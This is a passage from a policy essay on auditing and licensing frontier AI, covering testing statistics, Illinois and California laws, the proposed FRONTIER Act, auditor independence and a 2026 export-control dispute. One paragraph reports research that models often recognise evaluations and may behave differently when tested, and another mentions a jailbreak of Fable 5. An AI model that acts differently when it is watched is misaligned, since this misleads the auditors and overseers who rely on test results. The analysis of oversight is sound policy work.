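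The phrase "passed an independent audit" can describe an audit at any level. One signatory of the White House accord could hire an auditor for three weeks, a second signatory could hire one for a year, and both could announce that they had kept their word. Every published audit should at least state its level and list what the auditor did not see.

### What a test can prove

Testers can prove danger more easily than safety. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network once, it has the skill. If it fails, the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, and a patient criminal might get it to succeed.

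Repeated trials do limit how often a failure can be happening. Suppose a model gives forbidden help in a fraction *p* of comparable conversations. The chance of seeing no failure in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the largest *p* that still fits reasonably well with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/300 = 1%.

If the true failure rate were above 1%, 300 trials in a row would be clean, meaning free of failures, less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A bound of 1% allows up to 10,000 failures in a million comparable uses. The true number may be zero, but 300 trials cannot establish that. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million clean trials, and a company whose agents ran a billion times could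 still have up to 1,000 failures.

The calculation also relies on assumptions that real tests often don't meet. If the 300 trials consist of 30 situations repeated ten times each, and the model always reacts to a situation in the same way, there are effectively only 30 trials and the bound rises to nearly 10%. If the program that grades the answers misses half of the failures, the bound for 300 independent trials doubles to 2%. Selective reporting can mislead even more. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. A developer that repeats the whole test 20 times has about a 64% chance of at least one such run, and could show the auditor only that one. An auditor therefore needs the log of every attempt.

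If each trial took an hour, 10,000 copies of a model working at once could run 3 million trials in 300 hours, or about 12 days. Inventing millions of realistic and truly different situations is much harder, as is deciding whether the model failed in each. A low average failure rate also offers little protection against attackers, because they search for the rare situation in which the safeguards break.

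Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people. This does not prove that models behave differently when they recognise a test. But if a model did, good test results would tell auditors little about its behaviour in real use. Auditors can reduce the problem by building tests from real tasks and by examining logs of ordinary use.

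### Illinois and California

Three state laws from 2026 deal with audits, but only the Illinois law requires them. The table compares the three laws with the proposed federal rules and the White House accord.

| Law, bill or agreement | Status | Main question | Must a developer undergo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Does the developer comply? | Yes, every year, if it is a large frontier developer |
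| California AB 1405 | Enacted; register of auditors due by January 2029 | Does the developer have the controls that state law requires? | No |
| California SB 813 | Enacted; criteria for verifiers due by January 2028 | What risks does the system pose? | No |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Proposed | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer |
| FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment | Proposed | Are the framework and safeguards adequate, and is the remaining risk acceptable? | Yes, if it is a very large frontier developer |
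| White House accord | Voluntary | Do the internal controls work? | Promised by six companies |

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois modelled most of the text on the laws of California and New York, but neither of those requires such an audit (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

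Developers must also write, publish and carry out a safety framework, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on the auditor's access and the publication of results. The audit therefore covers the first of the three questions. A company with a vague framework will pass more easily than one with a strict framework, which could tempt developers to promise less over time. State officials could resist that only if they judged the frameworks themselves.

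California has regulated AI auditors but does not require developers to hire them. Under *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. This is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. An auditor submits its name, certifications, methods and a description of up to 500 words, and the agency publishes them with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The agency does not test applicants' competence, but it can remove an auditor for breaking the rules, after giving written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

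Those rules bar an auditor from examining its own earlier work and from assigning anyone who, as the developer's employee in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The signed report must describe each deficiency, suggest remedies where appropriate and disclose gaps in access or evidence. The auditor keeps the supporting records for ten years. An individual may not negotiate for a job with the developer while taking part in the audit. An earlier draft would also have banned individuals from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature removed that ban, so an individual could now apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends.

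Licensed accountants who follow their own professional standards automatically satisfy the rules on independence and reports, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Accountants have long experience with conflicts of interest, but they also automatically satisfy the rule that a team must have the expertise the audit needs. The accountancy board might therefore have to decide whether a firm understood how to test a frontier model.

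SB 813 creates a second, more demanding status. By January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), which must show that they can assess the risks of an AI system. The law expressly does not require developers to hire one, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary and flexible. The final version passed the Assembly 67 to 6, and no senator voted against it, according to the roll calls in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

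Under earlier drafts, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. In the final text, an audit that follows one of the state's standards is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it. The change was probably right, because the presumption would have led developers to look for the most lenient certifier, and injured people would have borne the losses from the certifier's mistakes. But without the presumption, a developer has less reason to hire an IVO unless insurers or customers insist.

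The deadlines are poorly coordinated. The signatories of the White House accord are due to hire their auditors before California has designated any verifiers, and the first Illinois audits will begin a year before California's register of auditors has to open.

### The two examinations in the FRONTIER Act

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act would make every large developer hire a third party once a year to check whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework. The auditor would describe any material deviations, assess the internal controls, recommend improvements and sign the report. Neither side could hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

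The bill is less clear about which version of the report officials would see. Two clauses give them only the redacted report, while the bill's general rule on redactions entitles them to the full report. Congress should give officials the full report, since a developer is most likely to black out the passages on its weaknesses.

Very large developers would also retain an IVO for continuing assessment. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, which the bill defines by weighing a model's benefits against its risks. The assessment would cover the questions of adequacy and safety, and would include models that the company uses only internally. But the developer could release a model without the IVO's approval.

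To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan would set out the IVO's tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would check corrective action, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have to find that every element is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Panels of experts could advise on particular dangers.

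The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This improves on the yearly audit, because the developer could not soften the text before officials saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations. The IVO would have seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough, and the Under Secretary would receive it within 30 days of the original report.

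If an IVO learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report this within seven days. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could consider an emergency order. The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident or to check an IVO's findings.

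The bill is weakest when an audit finds a problem that is not yet an emergency. It would fine a developer that failed to answer the IVO, but it contains no express fine for one that answered and then did nothing. The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap, because the licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it is unclear whether that phrase covers developers or only IVOs. It would be safer to explicitly require developers to carry out a recommendation or explain their refusal to the Under Secretary, who could then overrule it.

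The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan so far that it cannot do its job properly.
- A material change has compromised its independence.
- Models that it verified fail to keep risk at an acceptable level, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out.
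- Its methods have become obsolete.
- It has broken its other duties under the bill.

The fourth ground gives an IVO a strong reason to speak up, but it may also encourage the IVO to list every conceivable weakness so that it can point to the list if something goes wrong. Officials would then have to find the serious warnings among hundreds of trivial ones. The rules could reduce this problem by requiring IVOs to rank their findings by severity.

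An IVO would risk nearly nothing except its licence. People harmed by a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. There is a case for some protection, because one catastrophe could cost far more than any small verifier is worth, and few insurers would cover a verifier without a limit on liability. But the bill also protects careless IVOs, and it sets no fine for those that knowingly mislead the regulator. Capping liability at a multiple of the IVO's fees would keep the risk insurable and still make carelessness expensive.

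Officials might wait two years or longer after the bill became law for the first report. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, developers would have a year after the first licence to retain an IVO, and the first report could take another six months.

### When the company chooses its auditor

The bill would let the developer hire its own IVO, and Illinois developers will hire their own auditors. An auditor hired by the company it audits can lose a client by being honest. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions.

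*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half, selected at random, continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements (a "back-check"). In the second year the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

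Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while back-checks put the figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the reported readings were just under the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then reduced their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

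The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so their separate effects are unknown. False readings were also routine in the industry studied, and an AI auditor with an international reputation may have more to lose. Even so, the result is hard to dismiss, because auditors from the same profession, measuring the same kind of emissions, reported very different results when someone other than the audited company chose them, paid them and checked their work. A rule that the fee may not depend on the result, which the FRONTIER Act and SB 813 both contain, would not have fixed this, because the auditors would still have wanted the next contract.

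### Inspecting the auditors

In 2001 the American energy company Enron collapsed after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. Companies still pay their auditors. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors pick some finished audits, read the working papers and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion.

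The board found that the auditor had not done so in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest firms, the share fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors deliberately pick many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a deficiency in the audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong. These firms work to detailed standards that the profession has refined for decades. AI auditors have neither such standards nor that practice, so they are unlikely to do better.

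Some evidence suggests that inspection improves auditors' work. Several foreign governments long refused to let the board inspect their auditors. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors of US-listed companies according to whether the board could inspect them. Those it could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Access was not assigned at random, and the countries that refused may have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with that of the back-checks in Gujarat.

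The inspectors can be a weakness. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board, and some of them obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then went back over the paperwork for those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The same could easily happen in AI, where a regulator, its licensed verifiers and the developers would all recruit from a small group of specialists. A regulator should share its inspection list with only a few people and choose part of it at the last minute.

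### Evaluators inside the company

An outsider who visits once a year sees little of a company's daily work. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers let third-party evaluators work inside their companies, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators can hear of a risky decision before the company carries it out, and they can observe models that are never released to the public. But unless a contract or statute protects the evaluators, the company can restrict what they see or end the arrangement. Evaluators who work alongside the engineers every day may also come to think like them.

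Aviation has tried a more extreme version. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of Boeing, the aircraft manufacturer, approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf while Boeing still pays them. An advantage is that these engineers know the aircraft better than any official could. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

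The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down on the signal of a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased the distance the software could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Key FAA certification engineers did not learn of the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

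In 2020, a House committee's investigation disclosed an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the responding employees who did this work for the FAA reported undue pressure. Congress changed the law that December. The FAA must now approve the individuals a manufacturer selects, and managers may not interfere with their work.

Commercial aviation remained very safe while the FAA used delegation, and the crashes had other causes too. Delegation did harm in this case because the officials had outdated information about the software and nobody was obliged to correct it in time. One important difference between Boeing's employees and embedded AI evaluators is that another organisation would pay the evaluators. To be more useful than someone who visits once a year, the evaluators would also need direct contact with the regulator, a right to see each major change before the company makes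 it, and protection from removal without the regulator's consent. Regular rotation would help to keep them from becoming too friendly with the company.

### A market with few clients and few experts

Government examiners would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor, because they have no contract to lose. They can also use classified information. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that one institution should not hold all the power over AI oversight. The shortage of specialists is the stronger argument, because food and bank regulators already combine such powers and courts can review what they do.

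The remedies from Gujarat depend partly on having hundreds of plants and many auditors, so that no single client matters much to an auditor. In accounting, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If one auditor served all six companies that signed the White House accord, earned the same from each and had no other business, each would provide 16.7% of its income. If three auditors had two of these clients each, each client would provide half of its auditor's income. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors could take on other work. That work would help only if it came from other customers, since an auditor that also sold advice to the developer would depend on it even more.

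Random assignment helps less in such a small market. With three auditors, a company would get the same one again a third of the time, and the companies and auditors would soon all know each other. Central payment would suit this market much better. Developers could pay into a fund, and the regulator could choose the auditor and set the fee. The auditor would then have to please the regulator to get more work, which brings its own dangers, but the regulator, unlike the developers, has no model to sell.

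The shortage of experts also affects the independence rules. Many people who understand frontier models have recently worked for a developer or own shares in one. A strict ban would leave too few auditors, but with no ban, many auditors would profit when their client does well. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. Recent employees could still work on narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. This seems a sensible compromise for a few years, if the published report lists the exceptions.

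A small market also makes it hard to punish an auditor. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 reduced the number of large accounting firms from five to four. When KPMG admitted three years later to selling fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors settled with the firm rather than put it on trial. Many observers believed this was partly because prosecutors did not want to be left with three firms. An Under Secretary with two licensed IVOs would face the same difficulty, since revoking one licence could leave several developers with no lawful verifier. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are, but these reports would only reveal the shortage, not fix it. Fines, bans on individual auditors and temporary limits on new clients would let the Under Secretary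 act before revocation became the only choice.

Back-checks don't require many clients or many auditors. In one respect they suit AI better than factories, because a developer can store the exact version of a model that the auditor tested, while a factory's smoke disperses. A second team can run the same tests on the stored model months later. It can also check whether the dates in the report match the company's logs. A judgment that a policy is adequate is harder to check, because there is no agreed measure to compare it with.

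The bill would let the Under Secretary order repeat assessments, but only as "necessary" for stated purposes, so a verifier might guess which of its reports would be rechecked. The bill could instead require government examiners to repeat a fixed share of the tests, chosen at random after the verifier has signed its report. A small team could do this even if the government never hired enough specialists to do every audit itself.

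## What a licence would permit, and how it would be decided

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model even if its own verifier had called it dangerous. A licensing system would instead require the developer to wait for an official to approve the release.

### What a state can license

In the United States, an airline needs a certificate to operate, a manufacturer needs one for each new type of aircraft, and a pilot needs one to fly. The Federal Aviation Administration can therefore ground one type of aircraft without closing the airline. AI law could similarly require separate licences for the company, the training run, the release of a model and a particular use.

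A company licence tests whether the owners and managers are fit to run an AI company. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants the US government to charter AI companies roughly as it charters national banks. Her National AI Charter Act is a framework released on 1 October and has not been introduced as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A new authority would charter companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would have to approve larger ones. Each charter would need reapproval after ten years. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and no company could own both AI infrastructure and AI systems. The framework does not define "AI company", so a hospital that adapts a model for its own use cannot tell whether it would need a charter.

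Approval by Congress is the weakest part of the plan. National banks get their charters from an official, the Comptroller of the Currency, who applies general criteria. Congress once chartered individual banks itself, and in 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the largest, the Second Bank of the United States, after a party fight. Members voting on OpenAI's charter would also consider jobs, donors and their party, and they would not have to give the company reasons for their decision. Even a well-run company can build a dangerous model, so the framework adds a separate federal approval for "high-risk" systems.

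A licence for the training run comes earliest, before there is a dangerous model to steal or misuse. But nobody can test the model at that point, so officials can judge only the developer's plans. In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposes requiring a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Applicants would submit plans for managing risk, including how they would shut a system down.

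The group would also license data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. That limit is too low. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so about 100 of them would need a licence. Even at perfect efficiency they would take

10²⁵ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds,

or more than three years, to train a single model at the threshold. The regulator would spend much of its time on university clusters and small cloud companies. A limit ten times higher would still cover any site that could finish such a run in under four months.

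A licence for a particular use suits products with a fixed purpose, such as the X-ray-reading software that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already reviews. ControlAI would have developers declare the purpose and sector of each application they build on a licensed model, with automatic approval for any that closely resemble an approved one. Licensing by use works badly for a chatbot, because its user can change the purpose by typing a different request.

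Most of the political argument concerns the release of a model. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) looks like a licensing bill. It would require anyone who develops a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. Publishing the weights would count as a release.

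However, the bill sets no pass mark and gives no official the power to refuse a release. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had failed every test, and the bill does not state that testing must finish before release. The programme would mainly produce evidence, and within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements. That order is sensible because Congress would learn what the tests can show before relying on them. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nevertheless predicts that the compulsory disclosures and fines will grow into active regulation, and notes that the bill provides no new money. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action since the bill went to committee in September 2025, and the bill will lapse in January.

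Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 is also milder than the aircraft regulation it is modelled on. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to block or reverse releases that do not meet high safety standards. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, provided that their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The spending threshold would cover an investor-funded laboratory without sales, which the FRONTIER Act leaves in its lowest tier. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the thresholds would probably cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta. An independent evaluator would examine four risks: biological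 weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse.

A manufacturer needs the FAA's certificate before it can deliver a new type of aircraft. Anthropic's framework would let developers release models without one, and an agency could step in only after finding one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required documents or evaluation.
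- The evaluator was not qualified or not independent.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. The framework also includes protections against abuse that governments could choose from. One would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk, and another would make it sue rather than issue orders. Under the first, officials who thought a model was dangerous could do nothing as long as the paperwork was complete and a qualified evaluator disagreed with them. That is a major sacrifice for protection against political interference, though events later that month showed why a developer might want it.

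China has the only system in force that resembles a release licence. Under its 2023 measures, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers the public a service that can influence public opinion. This is legally a filing, but officials examine the service before they accept it, so in practice the company needs their approval. A 2024 standards document sets numerical thresholds for much of the examination. The assessor asks the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

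The Cyberspace Administration had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and the total has grown since. By the end of that March, another 159 products that run on an already accepted model had used a simpler local registration. A state can process hundreds of applications if it replaces judgment with pass marks. But the questions mainly concern forbidden content, from subversion to discrimination, and a model could answer all of them acceptably and still be able to break into a power company's computer systems.

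| Design | What needs permission | Who must show what | Compared with drugs and aircraft | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayapal's charter | The company; release of high-risk systems | The company must show that a high-risk system is safe | The charter resembles an airline's operating certificate; the second approval resembles that of a drug | Framework, no bill |
| ControlAI's licences | Training run, data centre, application | The applicant must show that its plans are adequate | Drug makers also need clearance before the first human trial; nobody needs permission to design an aircraft | Proposal |
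| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Release, but only in the sense that the developer must join the tests | The developer must cooperate; nobody must show safety | Like a drug trial with no approval decision at the end | Introduced, in committee |
| Anthropic's framework | Nothing in advance | The agency must show a violation | Weaker than both, since makers of drugs and aircraft must first satisfy the regulator | Proposal |
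| China's filing | Public services that can influence opinion | The provider must pass set tests | Fixed tests, as for aircraft, but mostly of content | In force |

### One application

No AI law yet sets out a full licensing procedure, but the steps are familiar from drug approval. For example, a developer might want to offer a new model to the public through an API.

The developer first decides whether its model needs a licence, because it knows how much compute it used in training. If the regulator thinks the developer has miscounted, the regulator should have to show why. Otherwise it could bring any company into the licensing system just by asserting that the company belongs there.

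The developer then files an application that identifies the exact version of the model by a digital fingerprint of its weights and describes who may use it, how it performed in tests and what safeguards surround it. For the first few weeks officials check only that the application is complete, and the developer has to supply anything missing. The FDA has 60 days for this step and can refuse to review an incomplete application, which avoids months of argument over tests the developer never ran.

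The examination resembles an audit, in which officials or a licensed verifier repeat some of the tests. The developer has to answer their questions, and time spent waiting for an answer should not count as delay by the regulator. Officials then send the developer a draft decision with reasons, and the developer replies.

The developer bears the burden of proof, and this more than anything else makes the permission a licence. If the evidence leaves officials unsure, they refuse, but they usually have options between refusal and full approval. They could allow the release for vetted customers only, cap the number of users for the first month, or require the developer to keep logs of dangerous requests. The regulator should have to name the risk that each condition reduces. Otherwise officials could use conditions to obtain things that have nothing to do with safety, such as favourable answers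 from the AI about the government.

The law must also set out what happens if officials miss their deadline. The blueprint OpenAI published in June would require a government centre to evaluate each frontier model before release. The centre could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre ran out of time. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that such a check is only as strong as the centre's staff and tools. Automatic refusal would punish the developer for the regulator's slowness. Deadlines can also hurry officials into mistakes. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs approved in the last two months before an FDA deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. The estimate is very imprecise because few drugs are ever withdrawn, but an increase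 in risk is plausible. If the regulator misses its deadline, the law could instead let the developer release the model only to vetted customers while the review continues. The developer would earn some revenue, and the regulator would still have a reason to finish.

To renew a licence, the holder must prove its case again. The ten-year term in Jayapal's framework may suit a company, but most models will be obsolete long before it ends. A model's licence could expire after a year or two unless the developer showed that the old evidence still held. Changes made to the model between renewals raise separate problems.

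The regulator should carry the burden of proof when it wants to revoke a licence early, because by then hospitals, banks and programmers may depend on the model, and the developer has relied on the approval. It would need new evidence or proof that the developer had broken a licence condition. It would also have to give the developer notice and hear its answer, unless the danger was immediate.

### Standards for the decision

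The FDA approves a drug if its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who will use it. To apply the same standard to a model, let *B* be the benefit of releasing it, *L* the loss in a catastrophe and *p* the probability that the release causes one. Officials should approve if

*p* × *L* < *B*, which means *p* < *B* / *L*.

With a benefit of $50 billion and a possible loss of $1 trillion, the limit is 50 / 1,000 = 5%. If the loss could reach $10 trillion, the limit falls to 0.5%. Officials currently have no test that can determine whether *p* is 3% or 10%.

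A drug company can give its product to several thousand patients and count the side effects. Nobody can release a model a thousand times and count the catastrophes, so experts have to build up *p* from parts. For a cyberattack they might multiply the chance that a capable attacker tries, the chance that the attacker gets past the safeguards, and the chance that the model's help then leads to a trillion-dollar loss. One expert might estimate

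60% × 30% × 20% = 3.6%

and approve. Another might estimate

80% × 50% × 30% = 12%

and refuse. Tests bear mainly on the middle number. Even if a perfect test settled it at 30%, the second expert would still get 80% × 30% × 30% = 7.2%. The two would remain on opposite sides of the 5% limit, because they disagree about criminals and about the defences of banks and power companies, which nobody can learn by testing the model.

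The probability of losing control of a model is even harder to estimate. There is no human attacker whose behaviour can serve as a guide, models may detect that they are being tested, and Khan finds no accepted way to measure the risk. When the evidence cannot settle the probability, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer must show that *p* is below 5%, the developer fails, whereas if the government must show that *p* is above 5%, the government fails and the model goes on sale. The choice between Anthropic's framework and a true licence may therefore matter more than the wording of the standard.

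A law could instead require developers to show that their systems are safe. ControlAI would forbid any system without a robust "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system will not use its dangerous capabilities. A developer can make this case fairly easily for a model too weak to do harm, by showing that the model fails at tasks an attacker would need. For a capable model, the developer must show that the safeguards will hold against people who have not yet attacked them. Officials would have to refuse nearly every frontier model unless they applied the standard loosely, in which case they would be weighing benefits against risks without admitting it.

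Aviation uses a fixed ceiling on risk. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy an aircraft must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can work with this number because they know how often pumps and sensors fail and how the parts fit together. They have no such records for frontier models. A ceiling also disregards benefits. If the limit were one in 10,000, officials would have to refuse a model with a 1% chance of causing the trillion-dollar loss, even if its $50 billion in benefits outweighed the expected loss of $10 billion.

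A clear advantage of the ceiling is that officials can divide it among companies. Under the 5% rule, ten developers could each win approval for a model with a 4% risk. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. Few governments would knowingly accept that total, even though each approval looks reasonable on its own. Officials who weigh benefits and risks should therefore also set a limit for all licensed models together, even if they can estimate it only roughly.

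### The summer of 2026

The United States had a dispute over permission to release AI models before it had any law on the subject. On 2 June Trump signed the order that created the voluntary framework, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model instead of 30, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under the signed order, nothing in the section on the framework authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

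Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the company's most powerful models. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

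According to a Reuters report summarised in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026), the letter cited the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Anthropic understood that the immediate cause was a jailbreak of Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company replied that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that no developer could release anything by that standard. The two sides disagreed about how much danger the same jailbreak implied, which is a practical example of the disagreement over *p*.

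Export law was an odd tool for the purpose. The Commerce Department often sends private letters that require a licence for sales to particular foreign buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, and it had held in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter set aside.

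On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5. The same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, after the government asked it to delay its planned general launch. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a general launch, according to an Axios report quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

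Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, defended the letter before a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models and had acted on the risk of spreading this one. No other department had reviewed the letter, he said, because the law did not require it. He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, had complained to the White House beforehand, but he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He added that developers that ignored the voluntary process now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

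The administration completed the voluntary framework at the start of August but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the text, reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks but defines neither term clearly. While the government reviews a model, the developer has to limit its own employees' access to it. This is stricter than most public proposals, which focus on release.

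The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result licensing without a statute. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, uses nearly the same words. The description is literally true of Anthropic's models, because the company needed a licence. OpenAI received only a request, but it agreed two weeks after the government had forced a competitor to shut down its best models, and Kessler's remark about "tools" makes it hard to deny that OpenAI was under pressure.

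The critics' claim that the letter contradicted the June order is less convincing. The order's disclaimer only bars officials from using that section to justify a licensing system. It did not remove Commerce's existing export powers, and another clause expressly preserved such powers. Whether those powers cover a chatbot is a separate question. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Officials who truly feared a cyber weapon had no better law to use.

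The companies had no published standard to meet, no application to file and no deadline for an answer. Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because publishing them would help attackers and spoil the tests. But they could still publish the rules on who must apply, how long a review takes and where to appeal.

### Objections to licensing

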